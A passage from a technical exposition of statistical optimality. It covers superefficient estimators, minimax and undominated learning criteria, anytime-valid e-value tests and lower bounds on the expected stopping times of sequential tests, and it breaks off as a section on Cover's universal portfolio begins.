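A set of length zero can still contain the values that matter most. For example, if θ is the difference between two treatments, θ = 0 means they are equally good, which a doctor may think quite likely.

Hájek's other result of 1970, the *local asymptotic minimax theorem*, excludes no estimator at all. It judges performance at θ₀ by the worst performance at θ₀ and its close neighbours. For any estimator T_n,

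lim (c → ∞) lim inf (n → ∞) sup { n E_θ(T_n − θ)² : |θ − θ₀| ≤ c/√n } ≥ 1/I(θ₀).

The expression inside the limits is the worst score among true values within c standard errors of θ₀. For Hodges' estimator at θ₀ = 0, this worst score tends to c², which grows without bound as c increases, while the sample mean always scores 1. Vovk considers this perhaps the dominant way to judge estimators now. He finds it convincing when we have no reason to expect one value of θ over its neighbours, and less convincing when a value such as 0 is special.

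The problem has returned in modern methods that select variables. A *sparse* estimator sets a coefficient to exactly zero, with probability tending to one, when its true value is zero. Some of these estimators have an "oracle property", which means that in the limit they do as well as if the zero coefficients had been known in advance. Leeb and Pötscher (2007), in *Sparse Estimators and the Oracle Property, or the Return of Hodges' Estimator*, prove that the worst-case risk of any sparse estimator tends to the largest value the loss can take, which is infinite for squared error. In their simulations, the worst-case performance of one popular sparse estimator deteriorated relative to that of maximum likelihood as the sample grew.

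Some superefficient estimators are good. Suppose we estimate k unknown means at once, where k is at least 3, and add up the squared errors. The estimator that Willard James and Charles Stein published in 1961 pulls all the sample means towards 0 by a factor that depends on the data. It has a lower expected total error than the sample means for every set of true means and every sample size. If k is large and the true means are typically about one standard error from 0, its total error is about half as large as theirs, according to the limit that Beran gives. This estimator is superefficient when every true mean is 0, and it isn't regular there, so a theorem about regular estimators would leave it out.

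### Comparing methods across environments

Hodges' estimator does well at one θ and badly at others. To compare such methods, we need a rule for combining their performance in different environments. Three standards are common:

- A method is *undominated* if no rival is at least as fast in every environment and faster in at least one.
- A method is *minimax* if no rival has a better worst case over the environments.
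- A method is *instance-by-instance optimal* if, in every environment, it is as fast as the fastest rival for that environment.

Instance-by-instance optimality implies the other two, but it is usually impossible unless the competing methods are restricted. In estimation, a rule that always answers 0 is unbeatable when the truth is 0, and the same is true of the corresponding rule for every other value. An optimal method would have to match all of these rules at once. Requiring competing methods to be consistent or error-safe can exclude such rules, because they succeed in one environment only by failing in others.

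In 1967, E. Mark Gold proved a well-known result of the undominated kind while studying how a learner could identify a language from examples. The learner receives correct data one item at a time and names a hypothesis after each item. It succeeds if it eventually names the true hypothesis and never changes its answer again. In a simple strategy called *identification by enumeration*, the learner lists all the hypotheses and always names the first one that fits the data so far.

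Gold proved that no learner is uniformly faster than identification by enumeration, where *uniformly faster* means settling on the truth at least as soon in every environment and sooner in at least one. The proof turns any advantage in one environment into a disadvantage in another:

- Suppose that a rival settles on the true hypothesis h while the enumerator is still naming another hypothesis, g.
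- The hypothesis g fits all the data so far, so the same data could have come from an environment in which g is true.
- In that environment the enumerator has already settled on g. The data have refuted everything earlier in the list, and they will never refute g.
- The rival is naming h at this moment, so it settles on g later than the enumerator does.

The proof of Gold's theorem does not depend on the order of the list. Suppose a machine prints heads every time, or prints heads up to some toss and tails from then on. One learner lists "always heads" first. A second lists "changes to tails at toss 1,000,000" first and "always heads" next. If the machine always prints heads, the second learner's hypothesis is wrong for nearly a million tosses. If the machine changes to tails at toss 1,000,000, the first learner's hypothesis is wrong for just as long. Neither learner is uniformly faster than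 the other, and the theorem applies to both.

So every ordering of the hypotheses gives an undominated learner, including orderings that nobody would choose. Juhl's speed-optimality has the same weakness. Requiring a learner to be undominated excludes some wasteful learners, such as those that keep naming a hypothesis the data have refuted, but it gives no reason to prefer one set of expectations about the world over another. For agents whose actions affect what happens next, it may exclude nothing.

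### Ockham's razor and retractions

Kevin Kelly, a philosopher of science, has used a worst-case standard to argue for putting the simplest hypotheses first. In one example, a device releases finitely many marbles at unpredictable times, and the question is how many it will release in total. A method may answer with a number or suspend judgement, and it is convergent if it eventually settles on the right number. An *Ockham method* never answers with a higher number of marbles than the device has released so far.

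Kelly measures loss by the number of *retractions*, the times a method withdraws an answer it has given. If no marble appears, a convergent method must eventually answer 0. A marble can then appear, and the method must eventually answer 1. Another marble can then appear, and so on. A sequence of k marbles can therefore force any convergent method to retract at least k times.

An Ockham method that drops its answer only when a new marble appears retracts at most k times if k marbles appear. A method that answers 1 before any marble has appeared must switch to 0 if none appears for long enough, and must return to 1 if one then appears. Its worst case with one marble is two retractions, compared with one for the Ockham method. Kelly has to compare worst cases separately for each number of marbles, because that number has no upper limit and the worst case over all of them is infinite for every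 method.

The main objection is to using the number of retractions as the loss. A method that suspends judgement for a million years and then follows Ockham's razor makes no more retractions than one that follows it from the start, so the theorem doesn't show that Ockham methods are fast. If there are two marbles, a method that guesses two at the outset will even be right sooner than an Ockham method.

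Kelly can't count time instead of retractions, because the last marble may come arbitrarily late, which makes the worst-case time to the truth infinite for every method. This is a reason to count something other than time, but it doesn't show that retractions are the right thing to count. Someone who must act on the current answer may well prefer several quick corrections to one late correction.

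### Speed when the test can stop at any time

The traditional measure for tests is power at a planned sample size. An error-safe test lets the researcher stop at any time, perhaps because money runs out or another study reports its results. Pérez-Ortiz, Lardy and colleagues (2024) point out in *E-statistics, Group Invariance and Anytime-Valid Testing* that power depends on the stopping rule, so we can't compute it when the rule is unknown. We also can't use the probability of ever rejecting, because it equals one for every test with power one, however slow the test is.

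Maximising power at a fixed sample size also makes the evidence hard to extend with more data. As a bet, the most powerful test of the coin pays about 19 dollars if at least 154 of the 280 tosses land heads, and nothing otherwise. With 153 heads, the gambler has nothing left to stake on later tosses. The gambler who staked a fifth of the wealth at each toss still has about 64 cents and can continue.

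A more suitable measure is the expected logarithm of the evidence under the alternative. When the alternative contains many distributions, we again have to choose how to combine their expected logarithms. For a fixed batch of data, the counterpart of an e-process is an *e-value*, a nonnegative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 under the null. An e-value is *growth-rate optimal in the worst case*, or GROW, if it maximizes the smallest expected logarithm over the alternative.

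Suppose the alternative contains every coin that lands heads at least 60% of the time. The GROW strategy bets a fifth of the wealth on heads at each toss, as if the probability of heads were exactly 0.6, because that coin is the hardest to detect. If the probability is really 0.9, the evidence grows at about 0.142 nats per toss, less than 40% of the 0.368 nats achievable by someone who knows the probability.

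The *relative* version of GROW accounts for this missed opportunity. It measures how far the e-value's expected logarithm in each environment falls short of what an oracle that knew the distribution could achieve, and minimizes the largest shortfall. The two versions can lead to very different e-values.

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues identify a class of problems in which the two versions agree and we can safely leave out some of the rivals. A t-test, for example, concerns the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation, which stays the same if we measure in inches instead of centimetres. An *invariant* test also gives the same result in either unit. For fixed sample sizes, the Hunt–Stein theorem shows that, under some conditions, we lose no worst-case power by considering only invariant tests. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues prove the corresponding result for GROW e-values, under conditions that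 the t-test satisfies. Wolfowitz's objection doesn't apply here, because the excluded rivals can't do better in the worst case.

### Four senses of an optimal stopping time

We can also measure speed by the number of observations before a test rejects. This number varies from run to run, so we have to specify what "optimal" means. If I is the fastest rate at which the evidence can grow, the natural benchmark at level α is ln(1/α)/I observations. For the 0.6 coin at the 5% level, this is about 150 tosses.

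Let R be the stopping time divided by the benchmark, so that R = 2 means that the test took twice as long. Ram and Ramdas consider a series of tests with levels falling to zero and distinguish four senses in which they can be optimal under the alternative:

- *Almost surely*: with probability one, R tends to 1 along the series.
- *In probability*: for any margin, however small, the probability that R differs from 1 by more than that margin tends to 0.
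- *In mean absolute deviation*: the average of |R − 1| tends to 0.
- *In expectation*: the average of R tends to 1.

Optimality in mean absolute deviation implies optimality in probability and in expectation. Almost-sure optimality also implies optimality in probability, but not in expectation. Suppose the test at level 2^−k normally takes exactly the benchmark time but, with probability 2^−k, takes an extra 2^k times the benchmark. These probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability one only finitely many tests are delayed, and R tends to 1. But the average of R is 2 at every level, because the possible delay adds 2^−k × 2^k = 1 to the average.

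A small mean absolute deviation doesn't guarantee almost-sure optimality either. Suppose the tests are independent, and the k-th takes twice the benchmark time with probability 1/k and exactly the benchmark time otherwise. The average of |R − 1| is then 1/k, which tends to 0. But 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, so with probability one, infinitely many tests take twice the benchmark time.

Papers on sequential testing most often prove optimality in expectation. Ram and Ramdas give an example to show how little this guarantees on its own. A random multiplier Y equals 1/2 or 3/2, each with probability one half, and applies to every test in the run. Under the alternative, the test at level α stops after

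Y × ln(1/α)/I

observations, rounded up. With a benchmark of 150, half of the runs would stop after 75 observations and the other half after 225. The average is 150, so the tests are optimal in expectation. They are not optimal in any of the other senses, because every run misses the benchmark by 50%, however small α becomes.

Combining these tests with the best possible weights gives a WAIT e-process with growth rate 2I on the fast runs and 2I/3 on the slow ones. In a simulation that drew 30,000 values of the multiplier with I = 0.5, the growth rates fell into two groups, near 1 and near 1/3, and no run had the supposedly optimal rate of 0.5.

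Half of these runs beat the benchmark by a wide margin, which is possible only because the benchmark is not a real limit in this example. Everything that determines the rejections is available from the start, and Ram and Ramdas choose a number for I. With the coin, a test needs about ln(1/α) nats of evidence to reject on a typical run, so the proportion of runs that finish well ahead of the benchmark tends to zero as α falls. The average can then match the benchmark only if slow runs also contribute little to the average. For such a test, optimality in expectation therefore implies optimality in mean absolute deviation. The example is a warning about using the definition for problems where nobody has proved a limit on individual runs.

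Ram and Ramdas also give conditions under which the combined e-process has the full growth rate, at least in probability. The tests must be *nested*, meaning that a stricter test never rejects before a more lenient one. This always holds when the tests use different thresholds for the same likelihood ratio. For nested tests, optimality in probability is enough. Optimality in expectation is also enough if the variance of R tends to zero, a condition that excludes the random multiplier.

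### Exact, asymptotic or up to a constant

All four senses are *first-order* claims, because they concern only the ratio of the stopping time to the benchmark in the limit as α tends to zero. The gambler who sits out the first million tosses satisfies all four. For that delay to add less than 1% to the benchmark, the benchmark must exceed 100 million tosses, which requires α to be smaller than about 10^(−870,000).

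Wald and Wolfowitz proved a stronger, exact result in 1948 for the sequential probability ratio test. When the null and the alternative each contain one hypothesis, no test with the same two error probabilities needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. A test that starts a million tosses late does not achieve this minimum.

A claim of optimality *up to a constant* is weaker than a first-order claim because it allows a method to take some fixed multiple of the shortest possible time, even in the limit. Proofs don't always state the multiple.

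## The lower bound on every safe test

Earlier we compared stopping times with a benchmark of ln(1/α)/I observations, which is about 150 tosses for the 0.6 coin at the 5% level. For the coin, this benchmark is a proven minimum, and no error-safe test with power one can beat it on average. To state the result in general, let Q be the true distribution, let 𝒫 be the null, and let τ be the number of observations at which the test rejects. If the observations are independent draws from Q, then

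E_Q[τ] ≥ ln(1/α) / KL-inf(Q, 𝒫),

where E_Q is the average when Q is true. *KL-inf* is the smallest KL divergence from Q to any distribution in the null. (If no member of the null is closest, it is the limit that the smallest divergences approach.) Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, prove the inequality for every null and every alternative. Versions for particular families of distributions go back to Wald.

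### The proof

An error-safe test with power one must reject rarely when a distribution P from the null is true and always when a distribution Q from the alternative is true. It can do both only if it rejects on data that are much more probable under Q than under P, and such data take time to accumulate.

Let L be the logarithm of the likelihood ratio of Q to P at the moment of rejection. The data at that moment are e^L times as probable under Q as under P. We can therefore find the probability of any such data under P by multiplying their probability under Q by e^(−L). This step is called a *change of measure*. The data on which the test rejects have total probability 1 under Q, so adding up these products gives an average:

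P(the test ever rejects) = E_Q[e^(−L)].

If P can also produce data that are impossible under Q, the left side may be larger, which only strengthens the argument.

The average of e^(−L) is at least e raised to minus the average of L, because the exponential curve bends upwards. For example, if L is 0 or 2 with equal probability, the average of e^(−L) is 0.57, while e^(−1) is only 0.37. The test is error-safe, so the left side is at most α. Therefore

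α ≥ e^(−E_Q[L]), or equivalently E_Q[L] ≥ ln(1/α).

At the 5% level, the log-likelihood ratio at rejection must average at least ln 20, or about 3.0 nats.

It remains to convert nats into observations. Each observation adds KL(Q, P) nats on average, and an identity due to Wald gives

E_Q[L] = E_Q[τ] × KL(Q, P).

The identity holds even though τ depends on the data. The decision to make another observation uses only the earlier ones, so each new observation still adds its usual average amount. (The identity needs E_Q[τ] to be finite, but if it is infinite there is nothing to prove.) Combining the last two results gives

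E_Q[τ] × KL(Q, P) ≥ ln(1/α).

The left side is the total information the test gathers on average. The right side is the information needed to make an event certain under Q when its probability under P is at most α. The inequality holds for every P in the null, and the P closest to Q gives the strongest bound, the one with KL-inf.

Agrawal and colleagues reach the same result through a more general inequality. For any event that has either happened or not by the time the test stops,

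E_Q[τ] × KL(Q, P) ≥ kl(Q(event), P(event)),

where kl(a, b) is the KL divergence between a coin with probability a of heads and one with probability b. If the event is rejection, the right side is kl(1, α), which equals ln(1/α).

This version also covers tests that sometimes stop without rejecting. In Ramdas and Wang's simulation, a sequential probability ratio test took an average of 139 tosses of the 0.6 coin, fewer than the minimum of 149 for tests with power one. That test doesn't have power one because it stops without rejecting when the wealth falls to 5 cents. For a 95% chance of rejecting the 0.6 coin and a 5% chance of rejecting a fair one, the right side is kl(0.95, 0.05), or about 2.65 nats, so the minimum is about 132 tosses.

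### What the bound gives for coins

The minimum average numbers of tosses for a test with power one are:

| True probability of heads | Null | KL-inf | Minimum at 5% | Minimum at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.368 | 8.1 | 19 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.0201 | 149 | 343 |
| 0.6 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.0051 | 588 | 1,356 |
| 0.51 | 0.5 | 0.0002 | 15,000 | 34,500 |

Reducing the allowed chance of a false rejection by a factor of 50 multiplies the minimum number of flips by only 2.3. The distance between the true coin and the null has a much larger effect. If we count any coin between 0.45 and 0.55 as fair, detecting the 0.6 coin takes at least four times as many flips, because the test must now distinguish it from a 0.55 coin.

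The minimum can also be infinite. Suppose a company earns one dollar per contract on average, and we want to reject the hypothesis that its average profit is zero. If profits and losses have no known limit, the null includes a distribution that matches the true one except that, one time in a thousand, the company loses 999 dollars. Its mean is zero, and its KL divergence from the truth is at most about 0.001 nats, so a 5% test needs at least about 3,000 contracts on average. If the loss is instead 999,999 dollars one time in a million, the minimum rises to about 3 million contracts. Rarer and larger losses raise the minimum without limit, so KL-inf is zero and no error-safe test rejects in a finite average time. A known limit on losses makes the minimum finite.

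The inequality bounds the average number of tosses, but a lucky test can end much sooner. For example, 17 heads in a row bring the gambler's wealth to 22 dollars, which is enough to reject at the 5% level. The 0.6 coin starts with 17 heads about once in 5,900 attempts.

Runs that finish well ahead of the minimum become rarer as α falls. Take the level to be e^(−n), and suppose that the test rejects within cn observations, where c is less than 1/KL(Q, P). By that time the log-likelihood ratio almost never exceeds cn × KL(Q, P) by much. An event with probability at most e^(−n) under P therefore has a probability of at most about

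e^(−n(1 − c × KL(Q, P)))

under Q. These probabilities have a finite sum over n, so with probability one only finitely many of the tests finish this early. Agrawal and colleagues extend the result to all values of α when the tests are nested.

### Wald's test and overshoot

Wald's one-sided test rejects when the likelihood ratio reaches 1/α, and otherwise continues. With the 0.6 coin, it comes very close to the minimum. Before the last toss, the log-likelihood ratio is below ln(1/α), and a head raises it by only ln 1.2, or 0.18. So at rejection it lies between ln(1/α) and ln(1/α) + 0.18. Dividing by 0.0201 gives an average between 149 and 158 tosses at the 5% level.

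The *overshoot* is the amount by which the log-likelihood ratio exceeds the threshold. For this coin, it adds at most about nine tosses to the average, however strict the test. That is 6% of the minimum at the 5% level and 1.3% when α is one in a million. The test is therefore optimal to first order.

Overshoot also makes the test slightly safer than necessary. When Wald's test rejects at the 5% level, the likelihood ratio is between 20 and 24, so the probability of ever rejecting a fair coin is between 1/24 and 1/20, or 4.2% and 5%. *Nearly Minimax One-Sided Mixture-Based Sequential Tests* (2011) notes that adjusting the threshold usually can't make the error probability exactly α.

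Some problems have no overshoot. Suppose heads has probability 1/3 under the null and 2/3 under the alternative. Each head doubles the likelihood ratio, and each tail halves it. If α is 1/16, the test rejects when heads first lead tails by four, which makes the likelihood ratio exactly 16. Under the alternative, the lead grows by an average of 1/3 per toss, so the test takes 12 tosses on average to reject, which equals the lower bound.

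### The exact theorem of Wald and Wolfowitz

The sequential probability ratio test is exactly optimal for choosing between two single distributions, even when there is overshoot. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved this in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* for comparisons with other tests that can end by accepting either distribution. If such a test is no more likely to reject the null when it is true, and no more likely to accept it when it is false, then it needs at least as many observations on average as the sequential probability ratio test, whichever distribution is true.

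The theorem rules out a trade-off in which a rival gains speed under one hypothesis by being slower under the other. It also covers the time taken when the null is true. The bound for tests with power one leaves this out, and such tests usually run forever in that case.

*Notes on the Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (Skibinsky, 1963) gives a detailed version of the proof. The proof introduces a simpler problem in which each observation adds one unit of loss and each kind of wrong decision carries a penalty. A statistician assigns a probability to each hypothesis at the start and looks for the rule with the lowest expected total loss.

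- After any number of observations, the value of continuing depends on the data only through the current probabilities of the two hypotheses.
- Continuing is worthwhile when the probability of the alternative lies in some interval between 0 and 1. Outside it, one hypothesis is already probable enough to accept.
- Leaving this interval is equivalent to the likelihood ratio crossing one of two thresholds. The cheapest rule is therefore a sequential probability ratio test.
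- Conversely, for any such test and any starting probabilities, we can choose the penalties so that the test is the cheapest rule.
- A rival with no larger error probabilities pays no more in penalties. Its total cost is at least as high, so it must pay at least as much for observations.
- This is true for all starting probabilities. Putting nearly all the probability on the null gives the result for the null, and putting nearly all of it on the alternative gives the other result.

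Skibinsky found a circular step in the original proof. One could show that the rule with the lowest expected loss eventually stops by using the fact that it is a sequential probability ratio test, but Wald and Wolfowitz had derived that fact by assuming the rule had the lowest expected loss. The notes repair this step and show that the theorem holds without restrictions on the competing rules.

The theorem doesn't extend to composite hypotheses, which contain more than one distribution. The best test of a fair coin against a coin with a 0.6 chance of heads uses a different likelihood ratio from the best test against a coin with a 0.9 chance. If the alternative contains both biased coins, no single test attains the minimum for each.

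The theorem also gives no guarantee if neither hypothesis is true. Suppose we test whether a coin's probability of heads is 0.5 or 0.6, allowing a 0.1% chance of each error, and the true probability is 0.55. Heads and tails then almost cancel out in the log-likelihood ratio, so it takes about 1,200 tosses on average to reach either threshold. A test with a fixed sample size needs only about 940 tosses for the same error probabilities.

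One response is to minimise the largest average number of observations over all possible values of the true probability. Huffman (1980) combined one-sided likelihood ratio tests to do this approximately. As the permitted error probabilities approach zero, the difference between the procedure's largest average and the best possible one becomes small compared with the square root of the best possible one. This is more precise than a first-order result, but it still describes only the limit.

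### When the alternative can be arbitrarily close

So far we have fixed the true distribution and let α tend to zero. We can also fix α and let the true distribution approach the null. Suppose the observations are normal with variance 1, the null hypothesis is that their mean is at most 0, and the true mean is Δ > 0. The closest distribution in the null has mean 0, so KL-inf is Δ²/2, and the lower bound is 2 ln(1/α)/Δ² observations.

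If Δ is known in advance, Wald's test comes close to this number. If it could be any positive value, no test can stay within a fixed multiple of 1/Δ² as Δ tends to zero. Farrell (1964), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Expected Sample Size in Certain One Sided Tests*, proved that the average must grow faster for a class of distributions that includes the normal. *A nonasymptotic law of iterated logarithm for general M-estimators* (2019) restates the theorem for a test that decides whether a normal mean is positive or negative, with an error probability of at most δ whatever the mean:

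lim sup (Δ → 0) E_Δ[τ] / (Δ^(−2) ln ln Δ^(−2)) ≥ 2 − 4δ.

For δ = 5% the right side is 1.8. The "lim sup" means that the ratio comes close to 1.8 or exceeds it at arbitrarily small values of Δ, though it may be smaller at others.

The additional factor is an *iterated logarithm*, the logarithm of a logarithm, and it grows extremely slowly as Δ shrinks. For example, ln ln(1/Δ) is about 1.5 for Δ = 0.01, 2.6 for Δ = 10^(−6), and 5.4 for Δ = 10^(−100).

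We can see where the factor comes from by following the sum of the observations when the true mean is 0. After n observations the sum is typically of order √n, but by the *law of the iterated logarithm* its largest excursions reach about √(2n ln ln n) and recur indefinitely. A test that rejects when the sum crosses a boundary below that level would reject a true null with probability one. When the mean is Δ, the sum grows like nΔ and reaches √(2n ln ln n) after about 2 ln ln n / Δ² observations.

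Agrawal and colleagues give an argument that does not depend on sums or normal distributions. It uses a sequence of alternatives that approach one null distribution P, where the i-th alternative has a KL divergence of e^(−2i) from P. Let m_i be the average number of observations the test needs against the i-th alternative.

When that alternative is true, the test has at least a 50% chance of rejecting within a certain window of time. The window starts at a small multiple of e^(2i), because stopping much earlier would conflict with the first lower bound. It ends at a multiple of m_i, because a stopping time is rarely many times its average. A change of measure then shows that the test also has some chance of rejecting within this window when P is true, and that this chance is at least

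¼ exp(−2 m_i e^(−2i)).

If the alternatives are far enough apart, their windows do not overlap, so the probabilities of rejecting in the different windows sum to at most α.

Suppose m_i were 5e^(2i) for every i, a fixed multiple of one over the divergence. Each window would then contribute at least ¼e^(−10), or about one in 88,000. About 4,400 windows would use up a 5% allowance, and there are infinitely many windows, so m_i has to grow faster than e^(2i).

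Now let m_i be c × ln i × e^(2i). The minimum contribution of the i-th window is then ¼i^(−2c), and the sum of these contributions is finite if c is greater than ½. Since i is half the logarithm of one over the divergence, the factor ln i is an iterated logarithm. This factor is large enough to keep the total false rejection probability finite, but a much slower-growing one would not be.

This argument also explains why the bound allows exceptions. Someone who expects a mean of 0.01 can set aside half of the allowed false rejection probability for Wald's test against that mean. This test is quick if the guess is right, no matter how they use the other half. But they can't set aside that much for every mean. Agrawal and colleagues prove that, along any sequence of this kind, the proportion of exceptions among the first N alternatives tends to zero.

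### Robbins and Siegmund's mixture test

Herbert Robbins and David Siegmund found a test that achieves the iterated-logarithm rate. Their 1974 paper, *The Expected Sample Size of Some Tests of Power One*, approximates the average stopping times of such tests and compares them with tests based on mixtures of likelihood ratios. For normal data, Agrawal and colleagues credit Robbins and Siegmund with a mixture test that needs about 2 ln(1/α)/Δ² observations when Δ is fixed and α tends to zero. When α is fixed and Δ tends to zero, this test needs at most a constant times ln ln(1/Δ)/Δ² observations.

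In betting terms, a *mixture* divides the starting dollar among many gamblers, each of whom bets as if the mean had a particular value. The test rejects when their combined wealth reaches 1/α. This wealth is a weighted average of likelihood ratios, so it is an e-process.

One way to divide the dollar is to spread it evenly over all means from 0 to 1. If we group these means into bands, with the i-th band running from e^(−i−1) to e^(−i), the i-th band's share is proportional to e^(−i). When the true mean is in that band, its gamblers need about i extra nats, or roughly ln(1/Δ), to make up for their small stake. This is more than the lower bound requires.

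Robbins and Siegmund proposed a weighting in 1968 that puts much more money near zero, with a density proportional to

1 / (Δ × ln(c/Δ) × (ln ln(c/Δ))²),

where c is a constant. The share of the i-th band is then proportional to about 1/(i (ln i)²). Its gamblers need only ln i + 2 ln ln i extra nats, apart from a constant. The first term is ln ln(1/Δ), and the second is much smaller when Δ is tiny. Each nat takes 2/Δ² observations on average, so the total is of the order that Farrell's theorem requires.

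The iterated logarithm matters less if we ignore very small effects. There are only about 21 bands between 1 and one in a billion, so dividing the dollar equally among them adds about 3 nats to the evidence required, which roughly doubles it at the 5% level. Extending the range to one in a billion billion adds only another 0.7 nats. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2020), in *Nonparametric iterated-logarithm extensions of the sequential generalized likelihood ratio test*, similarly observe that their own test can leave an extremely small gap between null and alternative while keeping the rejection threshold practical.

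Some evidence also suggests that formulas for these limits are useful at ordinary sample sizes. In *Approximations to the Expected Sample Size of Certain Sequential Tests*, Pollak and Siegmund (1975) derived formulas for mixture tests and found in simulations that they were accurate for sample sizes typical in practice.

### Hypotheses without a parametric form

The classical results concern families described by a few numbers, such as normal distributions with different means. Agrawal and colleagues extend both lower bounds to hypotheses such as "the mean is 0.5" for observations between 0 and 1, with no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Many proofs in this area use densities relative to one reference measure shared by all the distributions. No such measure exists here, because any point between 0 and 1 can have positive probability under some distribution in the null, and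 a reference measure can give positive mass to only countably many points. The proof of the first bound avoids this problem by comparing Q with one member of the null at a time.

KL-inf then depends on the shape of the true distribution. Suppose that the mean is 0.5 under the null and the true mean is 0.4. If the observations are all 0 or 1, KL-inf is 0.0201, as for the 0.6 coin, and a 5% test needs at least 149 observations on average. If they are 0.3 or 0.5 with equal probability, KL-inf is 0.168, and the minimum is only 18. In the second case, to raise the mean from 0.4 to 0.5, a distribution in the null must give substantial probability to values that never appear in the data. The closest one assigns probability 1/7 to the value 1.

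The first bound needs no conditions on the hypotheses, but the iterated-logarithm bound does. Agrawal and colleagues give a counterexample that we can describe with numbered coins. Each coin is either fair or has a known bias that depends on its number, and the biases approach zero as the numbers increase. The number is visible on the first toss, so the tester knows which bias to look for and can apply Wald's test. The average number of tosses is at most

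(ln(1/α) + ln 2) / KL,

with no iterated logarithm. Each biased coin is close to a different member of the null, so their false rejection probabilities never add up under any single one. The iterated logarithm appears only when many alternatives approach the same null distribution.

A lower bound is most useful when some test attains it, and Agrawal and colleagues give sufficient conditions for such tests. For the first bound, it is enough to find an e-process whose growth rate is at least KL-inf under every alternative. Rejecting when it reaches 1/α then gives a test whose stopping time, divided by the minimum, tends to 1 with probability one as α falls. (Finding such an e-process without knowing which alternative is true is a separate problem.)

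The average stopping time requires another condition, because an e-process may take a very long time to reach its final growth rate. In one example, a gambler looks at the first observation X, waits for exp(X²/2) observations, rounded up, and then bets as well as possible. The wait is always finite, so it doesn't affect the final growth rate. But for normal data with variance 1, the average wait is infinite, and so is the average stopping time at every α. The additional condition excludes such cases by requiring a finite average time until the growth rate settles near its limit.

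For the second bound, Agrawal and colleagues estimate KL-inf from the data. Under the null, n times this estimate must stay below a constant multiple of ln(1/α) + ln ln n, except with probability α. Under the alternatives, the estimate must rarely fall far below the true value. They verify these conditions for means of bounded data and for normal alternatives to a broad class of light-tailed distributions.

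A single test can meet both bounds by running two tests, each at level α/2, and rejecting as soon as either does. One is optimal as α tends to zero, and the other is optimal as the alternative approaches the null. The probability of a false rejection is at most α, and the combined test is never slower than either component. Halving the level raises the evidence needed by ln 2 nats, or about 34 more tosses of the 0.6 coin. The extra tosses are 23% of the minimum at the 5% level, but this percentage tends to zero as α falls.

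These general results assume independent observations from a fixed distribution. Agrawal and colleagues cite a 2026 paper that extends the first bound, with matching tests, to Markov chains with finitely many states, where each observation may depend on the one before. They leave other kinds of dependence open.

Their optimality results are also first-order at best. When the alternative approaches the null, the lower bound and the bound proved for the matching test agree only up to a constant. For normal alternatives at the 5% level, the constant is 1/4 in the lower bound and about 600 in the bound for the test, so the best possible test's constant could be anywhere between them.

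## Tests that reach the bound without knowing the alternative

Wald's test comes within about nine tosses of the minimum for the 0.6 coin, but only someone who knows the number 0.6 can run it. Someone who suspects a coin is biased rarely knows by how much, and a gambler who bets as if heads had probability 0.9 goes broke on the 0.6 coin. The null can also be uncertain, for example if we count every coin whose probability of heads is between 0.45 and 0.55 as fair. The easier problem is an uncertain null with a known alternative, so we begin with that.

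### A known alternative and a null with many members

Suppose a gambler who knows the 0.6 coin wants to bet against all the coins from 0.45 to 0.55 at once. Staking a fifth of the wealth on heads is no longer a valid bet. If heads has probability 0.55, each toss multiplies the wealth by 0.55 × 1.2 + 0.45 × 0.8 = 1.02 on average, so the gambler expects a profit even though the null is true. The likelihood ratio of the 0.6 coin to the 0.55 coin gives a valid bet, which multiplies the wealth by about 1.09 for a head and 0.89 for a tail. These factors average exactly 1 with the 0.55 coin and less than 1 with the other coins in the null.

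Many bets are valid, so we need a way to choose among them. Grünwald and colleagues propose *growth-rate optimality* as a substitute for power. An e-value is growth-rate optimal if no other e-value for the same null has a larger expected logarithm under the alternative. The criterion uses the logarithm because we multiply e-values to combine evidence from successive studies.

Grünwald and colleagues show that, under weak conditions, the growth-rate optimal e-value is a ratio of two averages. The numerator averages the probability of the data over the alternative, and the denominator averages it over the null with specially chosen weights. Their theorem requires densities relative to one shared reference measure, and hypotheses about the mean of bounded data have no such measure.

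Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf (2025), in *The numeraire e-variable and reverse information projection*, remove this requirement. In finance, a numeraire is the asset in which one states the prices of all the others. Let Q be the alternative. Here the *numeraire* is an e-value X* that is positive with probability one under Q and satisfies

E_Q[X / X*] ≤ 1 for every e-value X.

The inequality means that if Q is true, no valid bet has an expected profit when we count in units of X*, just as no valid bet has an expected profit in dollars if the null is true. When the null contains a single distribution p, X* is the likelihood ratio q/p, so the average of X/X* under Q is Σ q(x) X(x) p(x)/q(x) = Σ p(x) X(x), which is at most 1 because X is an e-value.

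Log-optimality follows in one line. The logarithm curve bends downwards, so the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average:

E_Q[ln(X / X*)] ≤ ln E_Q[X / X*] ≤ ln 1 = 0.

Therefore, no e-value has a larger expected logarithm than X*. Conversely, suppose X* has the largest expected logarithm. Moving a small fraction t of the money from X* to another e-value X gives a new e-value, whose logarithm exceeds that of X* by about t(X/X* − 1). The average of this difference cannot be positive, so the average of X/X* is at most 1.

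Larsson and colleagues prove that a numeraire exists for any null and any single alternative distribution Q, and that it is unique except on events that have probability zero under Q. If Q can produce data that no member of the null can produce, the numeraire is infinite on those data because they rule out the null.

The numeraire is always a likelihood ratio in a generalised sense, because dividing Q by X* gives a measure P* with total probability at most 1. P* may lie outside the null, but it belongs to the *effective null*, which contains every such measure under which all the e-values for the null average at most 1. For example, suppose the null contains two trick coins, one with two heads and one with two tails. A valid bet on one toss can pay at most one dollar on heads and at most one dollar on tails. Such a bet can't profit from a fair coin either, so the fair coin belongs to the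 effective null for a single toss.

### Cover's universal portfolio

Computing the numeraire requires knowing Q. A gambler who doesn't know Q can try to learn the right bet from the data, basing each bet only on past observations so that the test remains error-safe.

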